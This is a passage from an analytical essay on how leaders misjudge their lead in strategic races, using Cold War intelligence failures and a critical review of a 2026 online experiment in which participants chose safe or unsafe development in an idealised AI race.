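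Analysts had given a range of dates for the first Soviet nuclear test, as a leader unsure of its lead should, but the 1949 test fell outside it. Even a leader that planned for the worst case in that range would have been unprepared. Burr reports in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that the CIA's director nevertheless said a few weeks later, "I don't think we were taken by surprise".

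The error arose partly because analysts didn't know how deeply Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. The United States had begun the project for fear of Germany, but the Soviet Union stole a bomb design from it. The National Security Archive estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two, so without it the test would probably have fallen within the predicted range.

Another reason was that analysts relied too much on evidence about heavy water, which would have been a good clue about Germany in 1942. A declassified document at the National Security Archive shows that in July 1949 they had firm evidence of a large Soviet program to produce it. They calculated that if the Soviet Union used only heavy-water reactors, it could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. But the plutonium for the first Soviet test came from a graphite reactor, as the Wilson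 Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains.

The two Soviet cases also differ in what the rival wanted the United States to believe. Stalin kept his bomb secret so that the Americans would have no reason to speed up, while Khrushchev advertised missiles that he didn't have. A leader that judges its lead by what a rival shows can therefore overestimate or underestimate it.

Dismissing a source because of a past error can lead to a new error. According to Kaplan, officials dismissed the Navy's low estimates of Soviet missiles partly because its intelligence chief had wrongly refused for years to believe the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. His office's missile estimates were nearly right.

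These cases don't show how often leaders overestimate their rivals. The German bomb and the missile gap are in the essay because the fear was mistaken, and the 1949 test is included here because the leader underestimated its rival. Estimating a base rate would require a list of every race in which a leader had to judge its lead, including those where it judged correctly and historians wrote little. The cases do show that errors can be very large. The missile estimate for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high, and no government should assume that its estimate of a secretive rival is right to within a few months.

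### An experiment on racing

Experiments let researchers watch many races under the same rules, which avoids the problem of picking famous cases. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. The main analysis covers 338 participants from 172 pairs.

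In every round, each player chose between Safe and Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Each round also paid a small amount.

| Payoff to a player in one round | Other player chooses Safe | Other player chooses Unsafe |
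|---|---|---|
| Chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Taking a risk was tempting even at the 90% maximum. If a race lasts nine rounds and both players always choose Safe, each earns 9 units and half the prize, for a total of 59. If one of them switches to Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, for an average of about 99. But the advantage disappears if the other player responds by choosing Unsafe once too, because the two are then level again.

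From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. People's willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its higher rate is only just statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

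The clearest pattern was that participants copied their opponents' risk-taking. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, which is equivalent to going from a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to a 70% chance. The size of the effect is uncertain. Among participants who had just chosen Safe, the odds were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high in the main analysis. They were only 1.3 times as high in another analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, and that result could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057).

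The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. This result is barely significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out participants' first-round choices (*p* = 0.11). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were further *ahead* were estimated to be more likely to choose it again.

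Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original predictions failed, and they warn that the results don't establish cause and effect. They also didn't vary the competition or include a group without a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to racing.

Governments may not act as these participants did. The participants played for a few pounds and had two minutes for each decision, with no advisers, voters or intelligence agencies. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas loss of control of AI would hurt everyone. Two players who both chose Unsafe also earned twice as much per round as two who both chose Safe, which made mutual recklessness more attractive than it should be in an AI race.

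The experiment also leaves out doubt about the size of the lead. Participants could see exactly how far ahead or behind they were after every round, but didn't know when the race would end. Szilárd and Ellsberg, by contrast, could not see their rival at all. A closer test of an AI leader's choice would hide each player's progress from the other, let them pay to see it, and make one player's setback harm both.
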